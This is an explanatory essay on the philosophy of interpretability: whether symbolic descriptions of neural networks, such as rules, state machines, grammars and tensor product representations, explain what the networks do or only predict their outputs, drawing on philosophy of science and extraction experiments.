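# Do symbolic descriptions of neural networks explain them or only model them?

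## Neural networks, symbolic descriptions and the question of explanation

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Such networks underlie today's chatbots, image generators and coding tools. Researchers often describe what a network does as a rule, a short program, a circuit of logic gates, or a tree of words and phrases. These are called symbolic descriptions because they use discrete symbols, variables and rules. The network itself only multiplies and adds numbers, and contains no written rules. Since the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have asked whether a symbolic description can explain what a network does, or whether it is only a model that helps predict the network's behavior without showing how it works. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, now also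 investigate this question through experiments.

### Numbers and symbols

The basic parts of a network have hardly changed since Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, set them out. (Connectionism was the programme of modelling the mind with networks.) Each unit takes on a number for a given input, its activation. Each connection between units carries another number, its weight. The influence of one unit on the next is the activation of the first times the weight between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences, usually together with a constant *b*, and puts the sum through some simple function *f*:

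*a*ⱼ = *f*(*w*₁ⱼ*a*₁ + *w*₂ⱼ*a*₂ + … + *b*ⱼ)

A common choice for *f* is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form a vector. The input goes in at the first layer and the answer comes out at the last. The layers in between are called hidden, and nobody prescribes what their activations should be. People write the weights by hand only in textbook examples. Otherwise, a learning procedure gives the network inputs and correct outputs and adjusts the weights a little at a time until errors become rare. The weights thus play the role that a program plays in an ordinary computer, and the largest networks may have trillions of them.

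A symbol system, by contrast, is what the neuroscientist David Marr called a formal scheme in a book on vision (1982), a set of symbols with rules for putting them together. Arabic numerals are an example. They have ten digits and a rule that splits a number into multiples of powers of ten, so that thirty-seven becomes 37. Binary notation has two digits and a similar rule using powers of two, and writes the same number as 100101. The symbols are discrete (no digit lies halfway between 3 and 4), and their arrangement matters, since 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4 and *cats chase dogs* is not *dogs chase cats*.

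*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast by printing two representations of one sentence side by side. The first is a tree of the kind linguists draw, with words at the ends of its branches. The second is a list of about fifty decimals, in which a reader cannot find the subject of the sentence.

### A task for both

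One small task will serve to compare them. Someone sees four items, in two pairs, and must say whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. Two diamonds followed by two circles: yes, since both pairs match. A diamond and a square followed by a circle and a star: yes again, since neither pair matches. Two diamonds followed by a circle and a star: no. As a formula, the answer is the truth value of

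(*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄).

The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version in 1983, and it became a test of abstract thought because it requires recognizing a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees can do it, while pigeons and several other primates have not shown success. Children can do it from about the age of two if they get some symbolic help.

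A network takes numbers as input, so each item, such as a diamond, has to be represented as a vector. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines a version in which each item is four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 and the whole input is sixteen numbers. Two items count as the same only if all four of their numbers match.

Suppose a network gets this right, and someone offers the obvious symbolic description. Call P the statement that the first pair matches and Q the statement that the second does. The steps are to work out P, work out Q, and answer yes if P and Q are both true or both false. Geiger, Harding and Icard draw this as a circuit of three identical logic gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs agree and 0 otherwise. Someone can offer this as just a formula for the right answers without claiming anything about the network. But anyone who offers it as a description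 of the network is claiming that something in the hidden layers stands for P, something else stands for Q, and the four items affect the answer only through these two.

### Why the weights do not display the rule

With very small networks one can sometimes read the rule off the weights. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, give one for the simpler job of telling whether a single pair matches. The items are *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂) and *b* = (*b*₁, *b*₂). All the first-layer weights are 1, −1 or 0, and they give four hidden units the values

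*a*₁ − *b*₁, *a*₂ − *b*₂, *b*₁ − *a*₁, *b*₂ − *a*₂.

ReLU sets the negative differences to zero, and the next layer adds up the rest. For *a* = (0.3, −0.2) and *b* = (0.1, 0.4), the four differences are 0.2, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, and the positive ones add up to 0.8. This total is the distance between the two items, summed over their coordinates. It is zero when the items are identical, so "same" means a distance of zero. Even here, no single weight means "equals". A person can see the comparison because the weights are few and tidy and the person already knows what to look for.

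Training produces nothing so tidy. In the same paper the researchers trained networks on pairs of random vectors, ten numbers to an item, with a hundred hidden units. That makes 2,200 weights for a job that one equals sign describes. After a thousand or more examples the networks were nearly perfect on vectors that they had never met in training. (The random vectors matter. If each object has an input unit of its own, a new object switches on a unit that was always at zero during training, the weights from that unit have never changed, and the network's answer is arbitrary. This was the true core of an older argument that networks could not learn sameness at all.)

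The larger obstacle is that trained networks tend to spread information over many units. Let P be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q be the same for the second pair. Suppose one hidden unit's activation is P + Q and its neighbour's is P + 2Q. Neither activation equals P, but twice the first minus the second does, and the next layer can do that subtraction with ordinary weights. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network never compares the first pair. With a hundred units and arbitrary proportions, no one could work out the mixture by inspection.

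Something like this happened with the four-item task. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network that solved it perfectly. No grouping of individual hidden units matched P and Q, but the researchers found a match when they rotated the layer's coordinate axes so that each new axis combined many units.

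### Three levels of description

A neural network can be described at two levels, the neural level in terms of activations and weights, and the symbolic level in terms of symbols and rules. Marr makes a finer division into three levels, which he illustrates with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because the rules that shoppers expect of a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, a returned item cancels out) define addition and no other operation. The algorithmic level covers the notation and the procedure, for example writing numbers in Arabic numerals and adding them from the right, carrying as needed. The level of implementation covers the physical device that carries out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register by different physical means.

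The levels constrain one another only loosely. For the equality task, the computational level is the formula, which several algorithms can compute. One works out P and Q and compares them. Another checks the first pair and, depending on the result, either returns the result for the second pair or reverses it. Yet another, if there are only a few possible items, looks up each set of four in a long table. The third level, for a network, is its weights and units. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to the systems behind chatbots in this way.

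Their paper also includes a case in which a description is accurate at one level but not at another. Researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in text. "It counts the letters" is a fair description of the problem GPT-4 had to solve, but not of the algorithm it used, because a procedure that really counted would do about as well at 29 as at 30.

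So a symbolic formula does not by itself show which level of analysis it describes. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) make this point about logic in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* A person or a machine whose conclusions agree with logic may be applying rules of inference to symbols. Or logic may correctly describe the problem, while a different kind of mechanism closely approximates the solution. Behaviour would agree well with the rule in both cases.

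### Matching the states of two descriptions

Comparing descriptions at two levels requires a way to pair their states. The equality task provides a small example. If we record only whether each of its two pairs is same (S) or different (D), there are four states. We allow one operation, replacing the fourth item so that the second pair changes from same to different or back. We can compare this system with a box that has two lamps and a switch that toggles the second lamp.

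| State of the pairs | After the exchange | Lamps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | SD | on, on | yes |
| SD | SS | on, off | no |
| DS | DD | off, on | no |
| DD | DS | off, off | yes |

The pairs and the lamps are isomorphic. An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two systems that preserves all the relations in question, so either system can be translated into the other without loss. Here, each state of the pairs has its own lamp pattern, and flipping the switch changes the lamps to the pattern that matches the pairs after the exchange.

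The last column, by contrast, is a many-to-one map, which preserves relations but sends several lower-level states to one higher-level state. SS and DD both go to "yes", while SD and DS both go to "no". The exchange always turns yes into no and no into yes, whichever pair lies underneath, so the answers follow a simple law of their own. But nobody can tell from "yes" alone whether the pair was SS or DD.

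Not every way of lumping states together has this property. If SS, SD and DS form one class, "at least one matching pair", and DD forms another, the exchange takes SD to SS, in the same class, but takes DS to DD, in the other. A state's class is therefore not enough to predict which class the exchange leads to, because the lumping discards a distinction that the outcome depends on.

The map from a network's activations to a rule's symbols is usually many-to-one. In the handmade network above, any positive total, such as 0.3 or 0.8, means "different", so infinitely many activation vectors map to a single truth value. A claim that a network and a rule are isomorphic must therefore be about something coarser than the activations, such as classes of activation vectors that the later layers treat alike.

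Systems also vary. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) point out that one can play chess with coconuts in the sand, and that no physical property makes something a pawn. They add that this is no reason to ignore the pieces, since someone working out the rules by watching games would learn a lot from seeing that the pieces in the front row all look alike.

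### The question and three answers to it

Two networks could both pass every test of the equality task but work differently. In the first, one part of a hidden layer's vector varies with whether the first pair matches, another part varies with whether the second pair does, and the output depends on those parts. The second network gets the right answers without ever separately determining whether each pair matches. The rule predicts both networks equally well, but it describes how the first one works and only summarises what to expect from the second. Geiger, Wu and colleagues consider it practically important to know which case applies to a given network and rule, because a symbolic algorithm that faithfully explains a network can support guarantees about its behaviour, and the lack of one could cast doubt on whether the network is safe to trust.

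A network's success at a same-different task does not settle whether a symbolic description explains it. Some psychologists have held that anyone who solves such problems must have a mental symbol for sameness. Geiger and colleagues (2020) object that newborns and bees are also sensitive to sameness, so this argument grants symbols to everyone and cannot explain why some versions of the task are so much harder than others. Their networks had no built-in symbols, yet one trained only on single pairs could be used, without further training, to solve the task with two pairs. They concluded that parts of symbolic reasoning can emerge from a non-symbolic learning process. Two of them co-wrote the 2023 paper with the rotated axes, where they and their colleagues concluded that a network trained on the two-pair task truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm. The two conclusions are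 compatible because the first is about what went into the network and the second is about what training made of it. Calling a network "non-symbolic" therefore settles little about the algorithm it implements after training.

The dispute began over models of the human mind. In the 1980s the established approach treated thinking as something like a computer program manipulating symbols, and the connectionists proposed networks instead. Eliminativism is the view that the success of networks makes symbols dispensable in a theory of thought. Implementationalism, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended in 1988, is the view that a network can match the abilities of a symbol system only by implementing one. Limitivism, Smolensky's position, is the view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice.

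Researchers now take the same three positions on trained AI systems, and McCoy and colleagues tested the positions on seven large language models. Griffiths and colleagues propose using symbols at one level, to describe the problem, and networks at another, to describe the process that solves it, though they leave open that the networks may solve it by implementing symbol systems. The biggest change since 1988 is in researchers' access to the systems they study. Nobody could record every cell of a working brain, let alone set each one at will. Researchers can do both with an artificial network, as Geiger and colleagues observe in their 2025 paper, limited only by how much computation their tools require.

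## Choosing a standard: useful models and explanatory models

Two networks can give the same answers even if only one works the way a rule describes. Anyone using such a rule must therefore decide what it has to do, besides predict the answers, to count as an explanation. Philosophers of science have debated this since the 1940s, mostly with examples from physics and biology. In one example that closely resembles the situation with neural networks, an equation predicts the behaviour of a nerve cell very accurately, but its inventors warned readers not to take that success as evidence of the underlying mechanism.

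### The Hodgkin–Huxley equation

A nerve cell signals with a brief spike in voltage. At rest, the inside of the cell is 60 to 70 millivolts below the outside. A strong enough stimulus makes the membrane permeable to sodium ions, which flow in and drive the voltage up to about +35 millivolts. Potassium ions then flow out, and the voltage drops again. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who had experimented on a giant nerve fibre of the squid, published an equation for the total current *I* across the membrane:

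*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *G*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *G*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *G*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

The terms on the right are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current carried by other ions. *V* is the voltage, measured from its resting value. Each *G* is the membrane's highest conductance for one kind of ion, and each *V* with a subscript is the voltage at which that ion would stop flowing. *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. When *n* is 0.5, for example, *n*⁴ is about 0.06, so the membrane conducts potassium at about 6% of its maximum. Hodgkin and Huxley could use this equation to derive the threshold, height and shape of the spike, its speed along the fibre and several other features. They won the Nobel Prize for this work in 1963.

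The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that the equation models the spike without explaining it. Part of his evidence is that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves denied that the good fit made their equations "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes. They had chosen the expressions for *n*, *m* and *h* to fit measured curves, and they thought very different equations might have done as well. They did notice that *n*⁴ could have a physical meaning. If potassium could pass only when four particles were in place, and each was in place with probability *n*, then *n*⁴ would be the probability that all four were in place. But they had no independent evidence for such particles. Craver compares the equation to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear using circles upon circles that nobody now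 believes in. He thinks the explanation came in later decades, when researchers found the proteins that open and close to let ions through.

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2013), points out that in the sentence after the disclaimer, Hodgkin and Huxley say they do consider it established that permeability changes of the kind they had measured are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena. On Levy's reading, they left out the molecules on purpose. The spike belongs to the whole cell and results from a huge number of small events in its membrane, so it depends on how many gates are open at each moment and hardly at all on what a gate is made of. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also holds that the model is causal and that Craver and others have misread the original work.

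Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what a model is supposed to explain. Hodgkin and Huxley's model explains why the voltage rises and then falls. The membrane lets sodium in first and potassium out afterwards, each in response to the voltage. They had experimental support for this, since they could manipulate the two currents separately. But the model only describes how the permeability responds to voltage, because for that part they had only fitted curves. Later research confirmed that they were right to be careful. The potassium channel does have four subunits, as *n*⁴ suggested, but the subunits change shape and do not travel across the membrane as the two men had imagined.

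### Four accounts of explanation

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from at least one general law and a statement of the circumstances. For example, we can deduce that a rod grew longer from the law that all metals expand when heated and the fact that the rod is metal and was heated. A law also has to cover cases that never came up. "All the coins in this pocket are dimes" may be true, but it isn't a law, because it gives no reason to think that a penny would become a dime if someone put it in the pocket. By this standard the Hodgkin–Huxley equation explains the spike, because the spike's features follow from the equation and the starting conditions.

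However, people can deduce many things from facts that do not help produce them. They can predict sunny weather from a barometer and the sunrise from a rooster's daily rhythm, but as Craver notes, neither explains what it helps predict. Similarly, one formula links a pendulum's length to its period, the time it takes to swing back and forth. People can use it to calculate either quantity from the other, even though the length causes the period and not the other way around.

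The philosopher James Woodward built this asymmetry into a theory of explanation in 2003. In his theory, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different, particularly under an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Pushing a barometer's needle to "sunny" does not clear the sky. Shortening a pendulum makes it swing faster, but slowing its swing by taking it to the moon does not change its length. Explanations in this sense come in degrees, because some let us answer more of these what-if questions than others. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test for neural networks. It compares the effects of interventions on a symbolic description with those of matching interventions on the network.

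Craver uses Woodward's idea to show why the distinction between modelling and explaining matters in practice. The poison tetrodotoxin prevents spikes by blocking the sodium channels. Someone with only the equation could set the sodium term to zero and calculate that no spike follows, but could not work out which substances would have that effect on a real nerve. Knowing about the channels would at least let them start looking for substances that block them. On this view, explanations are useful models that, unlike other models, people can keep using when conditions change.

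David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a stricter account in 2011. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the mechanism that produces it, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross takes them to claim that every explanation in neuroscience appeals to mechanisms. On their account, a model that gets the right result by a different process from the system's does not explain the system. For example, one can multiply with a slide rule, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people do not multiply that way. Craver calls a conjecture about how a system might work a how-possibly model, and a correct account of how it does work a how-actually model.

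Craver also warns against filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent". They are harmless as placeholders for an activity that somebody still has to identify, but they give only an illusion of understanding once people forget that they are placeholders. The warning applies to interpretability, where researchers use all three words constantly. "This layer encodes the subject of the sentence" can be a promising start, but without a description of the encoding it only names an activity that is still unexplained.

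Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. In his view, people use theories to explain things to one another, but a theory explains nothing by itself. Every why-question also implies a contrast. Suppose someone asks why a network answered "yes" to two diamonds followed by two circles. If the person means "and not *no*", the answer is that both pairs match. If the person means "when it got this wrong yesterday", the answer is that it has had more training since. A reply succeeds if it favours what happened over the alternatives the questioner had in mind. This fits everyday practice well, but it makes success depend on the listener, who may be satisfied too easily. Craver agrees that the context settles how much detail a questioner needs, but he holds that whether a fact is relevant to the phenomenon is objective.

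### Explaining without naming parts

Many symbolic descriptions do not mention units or layers. Their best defence comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who since 1975 has described a kind of explanation called functional analysis. It breaks a complex capacity into simpler ones that, exercised in order, amount to the whole. The rule for the equality task is a functional analysis. It breaks the capacity to compare two pairs into the capacity to tell whether one pair matches, used twice, and the capacity to compare two truth values. If Cummins is right, the rule can explain how something solves the task before anyone has found where the steps take place.

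Craver objects that a capacity usually has several analyses. Several procedures solve the equality task, for example, and a given network may carry out only one of them, or none. According to Craver, Cummins sometimes writes as if any series of steps from input to output would explain a capacity, which ignores the difference between how a system might work and how it does work. At other times Cummins requires that the analysis end in a description of neural mechanisms. Mechanists conclude that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, with gaps for later research to fill.

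In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that psychological models of how people recognise and categorise objects can meet the mechanists' own standards for a good explanation, even though nothing in the models stands for a component of the brain. Levy distinguishes a sketch, which lacks information that the explanation needs, from an abstraction, which leaves out information that makes no difference. We can tell which one we have by varying the missing detail. For example, replacing the gates in a nerve membrane with differently built ones that opened at the same voltages would not change the spike, so an explanation of the spike can leave out how the gates are built.

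The same reasoning applies to the equality task. The answer is the same whether a network stores the result for the first pair in one unit or spreads it over a hundred, so a description can leave this detail out. But anyone who uses the description is still claiming that the network computes that result somewhere. A functional analyst therefore doesn't have to name the parts, but does need some evidence that the steps take place.

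### A state machine extracted from a network

A finite-state machine is about the simplest symbolic description people fit to a network. It has a fixed number of states and a rule that picks the next state from the current state and input symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s needs only four states: both counts even, only the 0s odd, only the 1s odd, and both odd. Each 0 switches the count of 0s between even and odd, each 1 does the same for the count of 1s, and the machine accepts if both counts are even at the end. It accepts 0110 and rejects 0111.

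A recurrent network also reads a string one symbol at a time. It keeps a vector of activations and computes a new one from the old vector and the next symbol. Weiss and colleagues observe in the extended version of their paper (2022) that such a network is itself a state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. Researchers have tried to reduce these states to a manageable number since the early 1990s, at first by clustering the vectors and treating each cluster as one state, as *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts.

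Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a method that works for larger networks. They used a 1987 algorithm that learns a state machine by asking a teacher whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed machine is correct. They answered the first question by running the string through the network. The second question is harder because nobody can try all strings, so they built a rough second machine by dividing the network's vectors into regions, and looked for strings on which the two machines gave different results. If the network classified such a string differently from the proposed machine, the algorithm corrected that machine. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse, and the program split one of them.

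Weiss and colleagues aimed to extract a machine "observably equivalent" to the network. For simple languages they came very close, recovering the correct machine for seven benchmark languages, including the one with even numbers of 0s and 1s, in under two seconds each. On harder languages that need ten states, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random strings a thousand symbols long. But they note that even when their two machines agree with each other completely, neither is guaranteed to match the network.

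Suppose that the four-state machine has agreed with a network on every string anyone has tried. The different accounts then lead to different verdicts.

| Account of explanation | What the machine has to do | Verdict if only the outputs match |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation from laws | Entail the network's answer to any string | It explains, provided that its rules also hold for untried strings |
| Difference-making | Predict what happens under interventions | It explains the effect of changing the input, but gives no prediction for a change to the activations |
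| Mapping onto a mechanism | Have states that correspond to something inside the network | It does not explain |
| Answering a question | Favour the actual answer over the alternatives in mind | It explains why the network accepts 0110 and not 0111, but not how the network keeps count |
| Functional analysis | Break the task down into simpler steps | It explains, though mechanists would call it a sketch of how the network might work |

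The proviso about untried strings is serious. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses until it made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The obvious description of the network was the rule for such addresses. But within seconds their method found that the network also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign, while a search with random strings found no such error in 400 seconds. They could not extract a good machine from this network. One attempt had 134 states and did hardly better than chance on the training strings. The rule for email addresses was a convenient summary of the network's 42,000 answers, but it was false as a general claim about how the network classifies strings.

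For recurrent networks, a perfect match would show more than the table suggests. The hidden vector at any moment determines everything the network will do with the rest of the string, so two strings that lead to the same vector must also lead to the same state of the smallest machine that matches the network. Each vector the network can reach therefore belongs to exactly one state of that machine, which gives a many-to-one map from vectors to states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* cites Casey's related 1996 proof that a recurrent network that robustly learns a language recognised by such a machine must organise its vectors to correspond with the machine. Testing a finite number of strings cannot confirm a perfect match, so it is safer to examine the vectors directly. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure that uses the hidden vectors as states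 and treats vectors as one state once the network no longer distinguishes them.

Most of today's language models are transformers, which consult all the earlier symbols at each step and do not squeeze the past into one vector of fixed size, so this reasoning does not carry over to them. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars from transformers with nothing but their accept-or-reject decisions. To check a proposed grammar, they compare it with the network on random samples. For a tolerated error *ε* and a tolerated risk *δ*, the *i*-th check requires

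(1/*ε*)(ln(1/*δ*) + *i* ln 2)

samples, which comes to 74 for the first check if both are 5%. A grammar that passes will then, with at least 95% confidence, disagree with the network on no more than 5% of inputs drawn in the same way. This guarantee covers outputs only, and only for that way of drawing them.

An earlier method for extracting grammars recorded "reject" for every string with ill-matched brackets, without running the network on it. Using this rule, da Silva and Yovine extracted a perfect two-rule grammar of balanced brackets from a transformer trained to recognise them. Then they ran the transformer on ill-matched strings too, and it accepted 9,535 out of 12,001. The learning algorithm chose these strings as it ran, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often the transformer accepts ill-matched strings in general, but a single accepted string is enough to refute the grammar.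 The tidy grammar had come from the method, and a network that accepted every string of brackets would have produced the same two rules. When the researchers let the algorithm learn from the transformer's actual answers on ill-matched strings, the machine it produced grew from 2 states to 53.

Some extracted machines are meant only as substitutes. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) produce what they call surrogate models of networks whose inputs are numbers rather than symbols from a short list. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small network with discrete memory states that learns to imitate a larger, action-choosing network. The researchers set the number of memory states in advance, so that number is not a finding about the larger network. This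 is a drawback for someone who wants to know how the larger network remembers, but not for someone who wants to run the small one in its place.

### A definition for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the mechanisms inside trained networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes four conditions for an explanation in this field. It must be model-level, meaning that it is about the network itself and not the surrounding product, such as its prompts and tools. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions exist in the network and are not convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, following the steps from input to output without gaps. It must also be falsifiable, so that some possible result would show it to be wrong.

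Ayonrinde and Jaburi thus side with the mechanists. An account of how the atoms in a heated rod vibrate more and move further apart would meet their conditions, but "All metals expand on heating" would not. They still see some value in other kinds of explanation. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), lists simplicity, unification and appeals to general principles among the virtues that interpretability methods too often neglect.

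They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A description is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A state machine that reproduces only a network's answers is at most behaviourally faithful. The two-rule bracket grammar was not even behaviourally faithful when the brackets were ill-matched.

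But matching every step is not enough for a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what they call the straightforward explanation, which lists every multiplication and addition the network performs on a given input. This trace is complete and accurate, and it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. They still consider it a poor explanation in most cases, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For example, when the small handmade network for telling whether two items match is given one pair, the trace is a few subtractions and a total of 0.8, so the answer is "different". A reader learns nothing from this about the next pair. The sentence "the network measures the distance between the items and answers *same* if it is zero" is much shorter and covers every pair.

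The trace would get a perfect score for explanatory faithfulness, since its intermediate values are the network's own. A symbolic description has to match the network less closely in order to be short and general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi relate understanding to compression for this reason, but they add that a zip file is shorter than the original without being any easier to understand. How much precision a description can give up depends on its purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision than a rough idea of how to steer it. Craver similarly concedes that a complete description of a biological mechanism would be too unwieldy to learn from.

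Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network that does well on new data contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can uncover. They argue that its success would otherwise be a miracle. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, disagree and see no reason to expect a single true way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules in the same animal, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and intervene for a given purpose.

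The email network poses a problem for the argument from miracles. It made no errors on 2,000 new strings, yet it had not learned the rule, and Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small machine could represent what it had learned. So success on new data does not guarantee that a short explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves only conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, and they offer no argument for this.

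Even so, their notion of explanatory faithfulness makes clear what an extracted state machine lacks. The machine's intermediate steps are states such as "odd number of 1s", while the network's are vectors. Nobody can check whether the two match until someone proposes which vectors stand for which state.

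## Fitting a symbolic structure to a network's internal vectors

Comparing a symbolic description with a network's vectors requires a proposal for how a vector could contain symbols. In 1987 Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a method for writing a whole symbol structure, such as a list or a sentence, as one vector. In 1990 he suggested that networks might some day learn such vectors by themselves, though the networks of the time seemed too weak to do so. In 2026 McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, fitted tensor product representations to networks ranging from small ones that reverse lists to large language models. In most cases, replacing a network's own vectors with vectors computed from the fitted representation hardly changed the network's answers.

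### How a vector can hold an ordered structure

The simplest way to put several words into one vector is to give each word a vector and add the vectors. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then *dogs jump* is [2.6, 1.5]. But a sum is the same in any order, so *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* would get the same vector. To distinguish them, the vector has to record which word goes with which position, as well as which words are there. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

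One solution is to give *cats* as subject and *cats* as object unrelated vectors. This keeps the order, but a network would need a separate vector for every word in every position it can occupy, and what it learned about cats as subjects would not help it with cats as objects.

A tensor product representation has one set of vectors for the symbols, which Smolensky calls fillers, and another for the positions, which he calls roles. It combines them by multiplication. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is the table of all the products of a number from one and a number from the other. The recipe computes this table for each symbol and its position, adds the tables together, multiplies the result by a matrix *W* and adds a constant vector *b*:

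vector = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Each *f* is the vector of a symbol and each *r* is the vector of the position it occupies.

For example, to represent pairs of letters, let A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, let the first position be [1, 0] and the second [0, 1], and let *W* and *b* have no effect for now. C in first position is 3 × [1, 0] = [3, 0], and A in second position is 1 × [0, 1] = [0, 1]. The pair CA is their sum, [3, 1], while AC is [1, 3]. To turn CA into BA, we subtract [3, 0] for C in first position and add [2, 0] for B in first position, which gives [2, 1]. We can do this without knowing the second letter.

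Now let *W* rotate every vector by about 37 degrees, so that [*x*, *y*] becomes [0.8*x* − 0.6*y*, 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*]. CA becomes [1.8, 2.6], in which neither letter is visible, and BA becomes [1, 2], which meant AB in the old code. The structure is still there, because changing the first letter from C to B always shifts the vector by [−0.8, −0.6], whatever the second letter is, and changing the second letter from A to B always shifts it by [−0.6, 0.8], whatever the first letter is. Rotating the vectors back recovers the original code, and the next layer of a network can do that with ordinary weights. A vector of fifty decimals that looks like noise may therefore have the same kind of structure.

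The position vectors do not have to be at right angles either. Suppose the first is [1, 0] and the second is [1, 1]. Then CA is [3, 0] + [1, 1] = [4, 1]. To find the first letter, we multiply [4, 1] by [1, −1], number by number, and add the results, which gives 4 − 1 = 3, or C. Using [0, 1] instead gives 1, or A. The vector [1, −1] works because it gives 1 with the first position's vector and 0 with the second's, which removes the second letter's contribution. This operation is called unbinding. Zhang and McCoy (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that every position has an unbinding vector as long as no position's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

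The matrix *W* has two jobs when researchers fit the recipe to a real network. It adjusts the size, since a table of products rarely has exactly as many entries as the network's vector. It also absorbs differences that do not matter, such as a rotation or a change of scale, much as a height in metres and a height in feet are the same height. *W* and *b* do not make the recipe fit everything, however. If the positions are first, second, third and so on, then the vectors have to satisfy

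QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

for these letters and any others, because Q-in-first-position and S-in-second-position cancel out. A network is free to compute vectors that violate this equation.

### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy and colleagues introduced their fitting method, DISCOVER, in 2019 for recurrent networks. Their running example is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning QMZ into ZMQ. Its encoder turns the list into one vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone. They trained ten copies, all of which got every list in the test set right.

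Next they chose a set of positions and used a learning procedure to adjust the symbol vectors, the position vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's vector for each list was as close as possible to the encoder's. They kept the network itself fixed. Finally they discarded the encoder, gave the decoder the formula's vectors for lists not used in the fitting, and counted how often the whole output was correct.

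The letters are the obvious symbols, but there are several reasonable ways to define the positions. The researchers tried five such role schemes, shown here for the list QMZC.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after | 21 |
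| Neighbours ("Wickelroles") | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, the decoder's accuracy was at least 99.98% in each of the ten runs. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first. The bag-of-words scheme, which ignores order, also did badly.

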